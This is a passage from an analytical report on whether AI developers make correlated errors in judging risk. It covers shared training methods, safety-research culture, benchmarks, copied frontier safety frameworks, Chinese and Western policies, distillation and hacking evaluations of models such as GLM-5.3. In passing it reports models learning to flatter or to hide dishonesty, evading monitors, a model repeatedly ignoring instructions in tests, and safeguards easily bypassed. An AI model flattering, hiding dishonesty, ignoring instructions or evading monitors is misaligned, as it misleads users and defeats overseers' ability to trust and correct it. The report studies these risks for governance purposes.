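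*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes Ken Harper, a vice president at Microsoft's subsidiary Nuance, as saying, "Everyone's using the same technology from a modeling perspective." Harper thought companies differed in their data and how they used it to teach their models. It is harder to tell how much they differ now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes leading models as nearly indistinguishable at the technical frontier, but also notes that the companies disclose less. Models with similar scores could still have been trained quite differently.

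Companies that train models in similar ways are likely to get similar evidence about alignment. If people tend to prefer flattering answers, for example, several companies' models may learn to flatter. Training that penalises visible dishonesty could make a model more honest or teach it to hide its dishonesty better. Either would improve its results on a simple honesty test, and every company that used the method might take the improvement as a sign of greater honesty.

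Suppose a developer thinks a training method is equally likely to fix a problem or only hide it. A test has a 95% chance of giving a reassuring result if the method works and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Four companies get reassuring results. If the four results are independent tests of the method, the chance that it works rises to 93%. If similar training makes all four models behave the same way on the test, the last three results add no information, and the chance is only 66%.

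Even if similar training makes systems fail in similar ways, people will make the same mistakes in judging them only if they also interpret the evidence in the same way. The models in Anthropic's case studies of misconduct failed in related ways, and people noticed. Researchers at companies that train their models quite differently could also all assume that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well when it is more capable. Changing how one company trains its models would not correct that assumption, although the results might lead someone to question it.

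No study appears to have measured how much similar training leads companies to the same conclusions about alignment. To find out, researchers would need to give people at different companies the same test results and record how each person interprets them.

### The culture of AI safety research

People can also pick up the same ideas about risk before they join a company. In a 2024 ethnographic study of the AI safety community, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors looked at web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work in progress, they argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas come partly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its members work across the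 technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the ethnography's findings. The community is close-knit, has its own jargon and relies heavily on trust and reputation. A relatively small group has a large influence on policy. These traits help people exchange ideas quickly, but they could also produce what the paper calls an epistemic monoculture, in which everyone approaches a question in the same way. Ahmed and her co-authors did not measure whether the community's members make the same errors.

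Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk lost some of academia's strengths when they built a separate intellectual world. Some people enter that world through MATS, a training programme in which researchers from AI companies and nonprofits mentor newcomers. Two people who learned from the same mentors might later assess models for competing companies.

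Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety researchers work with people in AI ethics, a field more concerned with present harms such as discrimination. They selected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keywords. 83% of collaborations were within a single field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

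Safety researchers may therefore have few co-authors who would question their basic assumptions. But judging by the 83% alone would overstate the division, because about half of the authors with at least two papers had work that matched both sets of keywords. The study also left out work that appeared only online, which includes a good deal of safety research.

Researchers inside the safety community also disagree with one another. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewers found more opposition to standard views than they had expected. The sample is too small to show how common such dissent is, but it evidently exists despite the shared culture.

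### Benchmarks as a common yardstick

AI researchers also share a way of judging progress. They use benchmarks, which are standard tasks with scores that let anyone compare methods. Koch and Peterson traced this practice using 45 interviews, archives, and the titles, abstracts and topics of 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, proposed funding speech recognition through competitions. Researchers would run their programs on recordings they had not seen before, and the most accurate would win the grant. Entrants had to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules, and it won decisively the next year. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering". Testing programs on the same task can therefore expose a shared prejudice,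 although it can also spread one.

Benchmarks later helped to narrow the field. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet easily won ImageNet, a contest to identify objects in photographs. From 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied, while work on the other approaches that Koch and Peterson counted stagnated. They suggest this happened because the safest way for researchers to get a top score is to make small improvements to whatever method is already winning. Large companies had the data and computing power to do this on the biggest scale, and little reason to explore alternatives.

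This habit once led much of the field to underestimate neural networks at the same time. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Position* that support vector machines did better on benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and researchers turned away from neural networks. The scores were accurate, but they did not measure how well neural networks would perform with more data and faster chips.

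Neither work measures how AI companies judge danger, so the connection to risk is an inference. Koch and Peterson also do not claim that concentrating on one approach was bad for science. Lotfi and colleagues argue that people must first decide what counts as safe or aligned, and that nobody has shown that benchmark scores track real progress towards that goal. If companies all define safety by the same score, they may also stop looking for the same dangers. By comparison, a shared test can mismeasure one ability without anyone treating it as a measure of safety as a whole.

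### Secrecy, and what the job data leave out

Companies now share less of their research. Nolan cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish studies, particularly those that might expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

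Secrecy may make companies' judgments more independent, but it can do so by making each one less accurate. Suppose a developer's error has a variance of 1, half of which is shared by all developers. If secrecy adds another 0.5 of individual error, because developers no longer learn from one another's results, the correlation between their errors (ρ) falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The shared error stays the same size, and each developer's chance of taking a step whose true value is −1 rises from 16% to 21%. Staff moves may also matter more when companies publish less, because people who change jobs bring knowledge that their new colleagues cannot get from published work.

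The mobility data record where people work but not what they believe. Researchers could connect the two by asking staff at several companies the same questions every few months, including after they change jobs. If people who join Anthropic already gave answers similar to its staff's before they moved, that would be evidence of sorting. If their answers shifted towards their new colleagues' after the move, or their colleagues' shifted towards theirs, that would suggest assumptions spread through hiring. Moves prompted by something other than people's views, such as a company closing a team, would help separate these explanations.

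The questions would need answers that researchers could later check, such as whether an unreleased model will evade a particular monitor. The study should also include the executives whom Zeki left out. Ten companies make 45 pairs to compare, but each company belongs to nine of them, so the pairs are not independent. The study could therefore measure changes in individuals' views much more reliably than changes in companies' errors.

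## Are the companies' safety frameworks copies of one template?

Many AI companies publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Staff use it to decide which dangers to look for and how strong a warning must be before the company acts. If companies copied their frameworks from one another, they may all have left out the same dangers.

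### How a framework works

Most frameworks have four parts. A company first describes a threat model, a plausible way for its AI to cause a catastrophe, such as by helping a terrorist make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that threat becomes serious. It tests whether its models have reached the threshold. Finally, it lists the safeguards it will need if a model has reached it, such as blocking dangerous requests and preventing the theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model without restrictions.

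In the policies METR compared, OpenAI sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model is "High" if it could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and "Critical" if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI will not release a High model without adequate safeguards, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra's Critical rating for hacking was the first OpenAI had given any model.

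This design assumes that danger comes from abilities that a test can reveal before anyone is harmed. If the assumption is wrong for some danger, every company that uses the design may be unprepared for it.

### From a proposal to the law

METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Anthropic wanted its approach to be "exportable", and a year later it wrote that it hoped its example would help other companies write their own. OpenAI published a framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, not counting Shanghai AI Lab.

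Companies also had help with the drafting. METR's *Published company policies* links to two example frameworks, which METR describes as illustrations rather than recommendations. METR also offers there to talk to any company writing a framework. Researchers at SaferAI, which rates these policies, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework.

Amodei describes how safety practices can also spread through recruiting. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

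Governments then used the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London. A company can show that it complies with the EU law by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges it to give regulators a framework. The Code requires measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain how they set thresholds.

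These laws make the form of a framework compulsory but let each company decide much of the content. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, notes that under SB 53 a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The risk of a fine makes a company's promises more credible but also gives it a reason to promise less.

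### What the twelve policies contain

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies:

| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
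| Full elicitation of abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | None |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 included all nine elements METR counted, and Amazon left out only the conditions for halting development. But METR was looking for common elements, so the high counts partly reflect its choice of what to count.

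Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

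Anthropic now promises to delay development of its most capable models if it clearly leads its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if every competitor at that level can make such a case and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. It also promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but no longer promises anything specific about elicitation.

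If conditional and general promises don't count, Anthropic's changes alone would lower METR's totals from nine to eight for halting deployment, from eight to seven for halting development, and from seven to six for elicitation. The totals for thresholds and deployment safeguards would not change.

The break with the old policy may be smaller than it looks. In the forum post *responsible scaling policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says people had wrongly come to see the earlier versions as binding Anthropic to pause on its own. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in its policy that it won't keep. It also thinks the effect will depend partly on how other companies react. If they copy the change, several promises to stop could become conditional at once.

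OpenAI is also rewriting its safety framework, according to an August report, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The breach happened during a test, so safeguards that begin only when a company releases a model could not have prevented it.

### Copying or reaching the same answer

If capability thresholds are a sensible way to manage risk, careful companies could each arrive at them separately, so similar policies don't prove copying. Editors of ancient texts face the same problem when two manuscripts agree. A shared correct reading is weak evidence that the manuscripts are related, because both scribes may have copied accurately, but a shared peculiar mistake suggests that one descends from the other or both from a third.

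The documented history shows that the frameworks' general form has a common origin, and the wording of the thresholds suggests that some of the detail does too. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's framework to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Microsoft gives science or engineering education as its example, and G42 refers to someone with only introductory biology experience. Several policies also pair the danger of a relative novice making a known weapon with that of an expert making a new one.

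The companies could have arrived at the split between experts and novices independently, since it is an obvious way to divide the problem. They also compare models with different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is a person with only the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the additional harm it expects, and Meta starts from detailed scenarios of how an attack might happen. These companies seem to have adapted a common idea rather than copied a finished text.

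The similarity between the companies' lists of threats is harder to explain by independent analysis. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four areas of risk, usually drawn from the same few. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left others out. A company that had worked out its own list could presumably explain its omissions more easily, though it might prefer not to publish its reasons.

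### What every framework leaves out

Comparing the frameworks only with one another cannot reveal what they all omit. Stelling and colleagues therefore took their 65 criteria from a proposed risk management system that draws on older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored how fully each framework met each criterion, giving zero if the framework didn't mention it. The median framework scored 18% overall. Anthropic's version 2.2 scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%.

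Several gaps were common to all twelve companies:

- None had a real process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed in advance, and none scored above 10% for this.
- None published estimates of how likely or how severe its threat scenarios were.
- None committed to using what its testers discovered to revise its account of how a catastrophe might happen.
- All scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

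The first gap could matter most for correlated errors, because no company's framework requires anyone to look for new dangers outside the usual categories. A company might still find such a danger by other means. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promise in their frameworks, not what they do.

An omission is weaker evidence of copying than a shared mistake, because companies may each leave something out when nobody knows how to do it. If twelve companies write their policies independently and each has a 95% chance of omitting something difficult, all twelve will omit it 54% of the time. If each has a 50% chance of omitting something easier, all twelve will omit it about once in 4,000 cases.

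Estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is difficult, so the second gap could easily have arisen twelve times separately. Promising to search for unlisted risks seems easier. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for problems without a fixed list, in research published in 2022. The lack of such a promise doesn't establish whether the common form encouraged companies to think only about named categories or they all saw the same disadvantage in promising to search beyond them.

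### Relaxing a standard because a competitor has

Some frameworks also let one company's judgment of risk affect another's safeguards directly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the marginal risk of their models relative to competitors' models. Marginal risk is the amount a model adds to the danger that already exists. If a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company might conclude that its own stricter safeguards achieve little, and relax them.

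The idea spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy allowed for something like it only in an "extreme emergency", but its October 2024 update included a broader version. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published policies with related language in February 2025, and OpenAI added a section on marginal risk in April. The timing is consistent with copying, though companies under the same competitive pressure might have arrived at the idea independently.

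Before relaxing its safeguards, a company has to judge how capable a competitor's model is, how well its developer protects it, and whether matching that protection would add much risk. Williams and colleagues point out that companies have trouble assessing even their own models and may keep some safeguards secret. Competitive pressure could make them too ready to believe a competitor's safeguards are weak.

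Suppose companies A and B each receive 1,000 dangerous requests a year and block 99% of them, so 20 get through in total. Each allows itself to lower its safeguards to the other's level. B keeps one of its filters secret, and A wrongly concludes that B blocks only 95%. A lowers its own rate to 95%, which lets 50 of its requests through. B then tests A's model, correctly finds that it blocks 95%, and lowers its own rate to match. In total, 100 dangerous requests get through, five times as many as before.

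B has made no mistake about A. If A checks again, it will find that B does block 95%, which will make A's original error look correct.

Now suppose each company independently has a 10% chance of making the first mistake. If a mistake affected only the company that made it, both would lower their safeguards 1% of the time. Because each lowers its safeguards when the other does, both do so 19% of the time. With six companies that all follow one another, all six lower their safeguards 47% of the time. Correlated errors normally make it less likely that any company errs. Here, that chance is the same as if the companies were independent, but a single error weakens every company's safeguards.

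OpenAI's clause partly protects against this by requiring the company to rigorously confirm what its competitor has done, announce any change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. If both companies followed that rule, A might drop to 96% and B to 97%. If A then checked again accurately, it would find that its safeguards were weaker than B's and would have to raise them. A public announcement would also give B a chance to correct A.

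The protection fails if both companies consistently underestimate each other. Suppose each thinks the other blocks four percentage points less than it really does, and stays one point above that estimate. A then drops to 96%, B to 93%, A to 90% and B to 87%, while each still believes it is the more careful company. OpenAI also requires that a change not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which ought to stop the decline, but the company makes that assessment itself.

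Even an accurate comparison can increase the danger. Williams and colleagues note that a criminal may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may combine two models that are good at different things. Accidents will probably increase as more people use poorly protected models. Each such model also adds a separate chance of a model escaping human control.

Meta's framework has a different problem. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies release equally dangerous models and either would be enough for an attack, then on a literal reading neither model reaches the threshold, because the attacker could have used the other. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who develops cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's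 operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

Anthropic now has stricter rules for using this kind of argument. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain what it knows about competitors' safeguards. Comparisons can raise its standards too, because it promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and no more costly.

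The promises to delay are closer to being tested than when Anthropic wrote them. They depend partly on whether a model has crossed a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic defines partly as AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models, and was still evaluating the implications. But to count as being in the lead, Anthropic needs clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, which will be hard to get if its American competitors are only months behind.

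### What companies gain from a common form

Similar frameworks have advantages. METR could count promises, and Stelling and colleagues could score them, because most of the policies address the same questions. Regulators can compare companies in the same way. A written threshold also gives outsiders something specific to dispute.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example. In August 2026 the company reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. METR could challenge Anthropic's numbers in detail, but it may be less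 likely to question the framework template, which it helped invent.

Copying can also spread good practice. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If all twelve frameworks were identical, that score would equal the median, so companies still have much to learn from one another. Governance has the most room for improvement, with a median of 20% and a best available score of 75%. Anthropic, for instance, described in detail the role of an executive in charge of risk, while most companies did not mention one.

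But even a company that copied all the best existing provisions would miss the other 46 points, since no framework earned them. Those provisions score lowest on analysing and evaluating risk, where they add up to only 39%. Companies may need ideas from outside the field to go further. It is also uncertain how much a high score would reduce the danger. Stelling and colleagues set a deliberately demanding standard, but a company can break even a well-written promise. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised to publish.

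### Where the policies differ

Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, focuses instead on harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. It explicitly excludes the risk that AI could act or copy itself beyond human control, arguing that research on this risk lacks mature methods and clear theories of how the harm would occur. NVIDIA also includes large-scale discrimination, and its assessment depends on a system's intended use and how independently it operates. These are real differences of judgment, but neither company is among the leading developers of frontier models, so the differences do little to make the leaders' judgments more independent of one another.

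According to METR, xAI and Magic rely more than most companies on benchmark scores. An exact threshold leaves a company less room to persuade itself that a dangerous model is safe, but a fault in the test can make the score misleading, and the company can still change or remove the threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version, published in August 2025. Grok 4, released that July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

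The leading companies' lists of threats have also begun to diverge. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not list as a threshold. Anthropic has added a threshold for misaligned AI that people rely on heavily in high-stakes work. Its current table has no threshold for cyberattacks, although it still tests its models' hacking ability. Anthropic has replaced fixed lists of future safeguards with a general requirement for strong arguments that the risk is low. This gives its staff more freedom to notice something the old lists missed, but it leaves outsiders with less to compare.

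Some important decisions do not depend on these texts. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit, even if no model has crossed a threshold.

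## Do Chinese and Western developers judge risk independently?

METR's comparison of safety policies covers twelve companies, none of them Chinese. Chinese developers answer to a different government, and several of them let anyone download the weights of their best models. These differences might lead them to make different mistakes about risk from Western companies.

One wrong decision to release an open-weight model could be enough to cause harm, because nobody can recall the model once other people have copies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

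### Policies with a common ancestor

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a risk management framework as a model for other developers. It sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. Reaching the yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and more oversight, and crossing the red line can stop further development or release.

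Under the framework, developers should use WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench to assess biological weapons risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). WMDP-Bio is a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and LAB-Bench tests skills that biologists use in research. American organisations developed both, so any errors in them will affect both Chinese developers that follow the framework and Western developers that use the same tests.

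Zhang and colleagues write that other jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions" to China's about catastrophic risk. "Independently" seems too strong, at least for the frameworks. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which sets out ideas behind the Shanghai laboratory's safety work, describes the yellow line as a way to "complement and extend" policies such as Anthropic's.

The Chinese industry's voluntary commitments are also modelled on Western ones. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised to assess their models' safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that these promises closely resemble those developers made at the Seoul summit. The people who drew up the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies beforehand, according to the Carnegie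 Endowment (2025). A second version, in July 2025, added a promise to pay more attention to how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields", and five new companies signed it. Each company still sets its own limits on risk, so its signature doesn't show how it would judge a particular model.

In November 2026 Concordia and Z.ai published a companion framework for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). It draws on research by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI. Tse, Galeev and colleagues discussed the subject at workshops in Paris and Shanghai, and they thank Stephen Casper, who co-wrote several of the Western papers they cite, for his comments. These exchanges probably improved the framework, but they also make its view of risk less independent.

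Tse and colleagues depart from frameworks written for closed models by arguing that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because developers cannot monitor how people use an open-weight model or stop them from removing its safeguards. A Chinese company that followed this advice would hold back some models that a Western company would release behind its own controls.

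Their advice also makes Chinese caution depend on Western judgments. They recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for a release that surpasses the best closed models, but only simplified tests for one well below them. If Western companies have underestimated the danger of models already on sale, a Chinese developer with a slightly weaker model may underestimate the same danger. The closed models may also have done little harm only because their developers were monitoring them.

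### What the Chinese government checks

Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to register public AI services with regulators and pass a security assessment before launch if the services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators therefore have a say in whether these services are released, whereas American companies have mostly made that decision themselves.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules primarily target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. Companies must show that their models uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, respect individual rights and are reasonably reliable. GB/T 45654, a recommended national standard from April 2025, gives detailed criteria for 31 kinds of risk in much the same areas. A model could presumably meet the standard and still help someone make a biological weapon.

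In February 2025, a new Chinese national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September define ten types of AI incident and four levels of severity, and cover how companies should prepare for incidents, detect them early, respond and recover.

This approach comes from the management of disasters and accidents, so its weaknesses may well differ from those of Western frameworks. Testing before release fails if the tests miss a danger. Emergency response can still work in that case, but fails if the damage spreads before anyone notices. A country that did both well would have two separate chances to avoid a catastrophe.

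Zhang and colleagues want China to require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain frontier safety policies. China's plans for national technical standards already refer to frontier risks, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*. Such a requirement would fill a gap in what China checks, but if regulators chose WMDP-Bio and similar tests, Chinese and Western developers' errors would become more alike.

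Some Chinese organizations outside the companies already run their own tests. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could obtain complete attack code.

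### Training on a rival's answers

Chinese and American models may also resemble each other because some developers train their models on a rival's output. In this technique, called distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on answers or task demonstrations from a strong "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe the practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model.

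In September 2026 US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. American officials had raised the matter in July in Chengdu, where their Chinese counterparts called distillation a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

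The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

A student model can learn a teacher model's mistakes along with its skills. Suppose the teacher misjudges 20% of questions about whether a request is dangerous. The student copies the teacher's answer on half of the questions and judges the rest independently, with the same error rate. The two models are then wrong together on 12% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

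Developers can remove many mistakes before training if they can check the answers. It is fairly easy to check whether a computer program works but much harder to check an opinion about risk, so the errors most likely to pass from teacher to student may be the ones that matter most for safety.

Like similar training, similar models lead developers to the same errors only if the developers also interpret the evidence in the same way. Distillation can also pass on a skill, such as writing exploits, without teaching the student model when to refuse. The teacher model's safety results would then be a poor guide to the student.

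The Reuters review traced how companies use distillation but did not examine whether student models repeat their teachers' errors. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, but they also learn from much of the same text, so it is unclear how much distillation contributes. Researchers could find out by comparing a student's wrong answers with its teacher's before and after distillation.

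Errors can spread from open-weight models too. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few open models, a flaw in one model can cause correlated failures. The original developer can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it.

### Five testers and one hacking test

Chinese and Western assessments overlap most clearly in cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic both use ExploitBench, the test built on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. So does Z.ai, according to figures from its model card in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used ExploitBench for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and it used the test again with UK AISI to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The results overlap for GLM-5.2:

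| Model | Who ran ExploitBench | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 21.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | CAISI | 57.2% |

The three scores for GLM-5.2 are only three points apart, which suggests that Z.ai ran the test properly and reported the result honestly. But this agreement cannot show whether ExploitBench measures the danger well. If it doesn't, two American companies, a Chinese company and two governments could all misjudge the danger in the same way.

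The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A simulated attack on a company network gave a more worrying picture. The attack had 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and Kimi K3 completed all of them in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so it was easier than a real attack, but someone who had seen only the ExploitBench result might not have expected the model to finish at all.

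GLM-5.3, released in August, exposed a weakness shared by Z.ai's own tests and the government's. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to further training, which more than doubled the ExploitBench score. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 therefore probably understated what a well-funded group could have done by training the downloaded model further. CAISI tested the model as Z.ai had released it, with its built-in safeguards in place. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a skilled group could get out of it, which would have caught more of this danger.

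Outside tests can also show that a developer is too optimistic about its own product. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming ability. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 42% and Opus 4.8 at 61%. The two models scored almost the same, about 91%, on a public set of science questions. Models may have seen public questions in training, so relying on them could make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. Western companies that overestimated Chinese models in this way would feel more pressure to hurry.

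### A disagreement about one model

GLM-5.3 is a rare case in which developers in both countries publicly assessed the same model. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai gave selected security firms access first. Anthropic had also given trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview that spring, so Z.ai may have borrowed the idea.

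A Concordia researcher said in ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, as far as they knew, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. Tse and colleagues later presented the release as an example of choosing a suitable way to publish a model, although three of the eight contributors work for Z.ai.

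By contrast, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards, since simple techniques usually got round them. Anthropic has a commercial reason to criticise Z.ai, a competitor. But the two assessments may also have covered different ways of running the model. Screening and monitoring can work while Z.ai hosts it, but people who download the weights can run it without them.

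In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular is independent of Z.ai, but it also tests models for OpenAI, so outside evidence about the two companies' models comes partly from the same people.

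All of these assessors agreed that the model was good at hacking but disagreed about whether the safeguards were adequate. On this evidence, Chinese and Western developers' errors are more correlated when they measure hacking ability than when they decide what to do about it, though one model is not enough to estimate either correlation.

### Tests that only one side runs

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long reports on their models' abilities in biology, hacking and AI research. Chinese companies have generally published less about such dangers. Z.ai reported no results on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking for GLM-5.2, though two months later it reported several hacking scores for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves but did not disclose the results, according to Zhang and colleagues. Alibaba has promised to test its models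 before release, but that promise includes no test results.

DeepSeek's unpublished tests may reflect an independent judgment of risk, but other developers can learn little from them. When DeepSeek releases a model, other developers cannot tell whether DeepSeek found no danger, found a danger and accepted the risk, or ran tests too weak to find anything.

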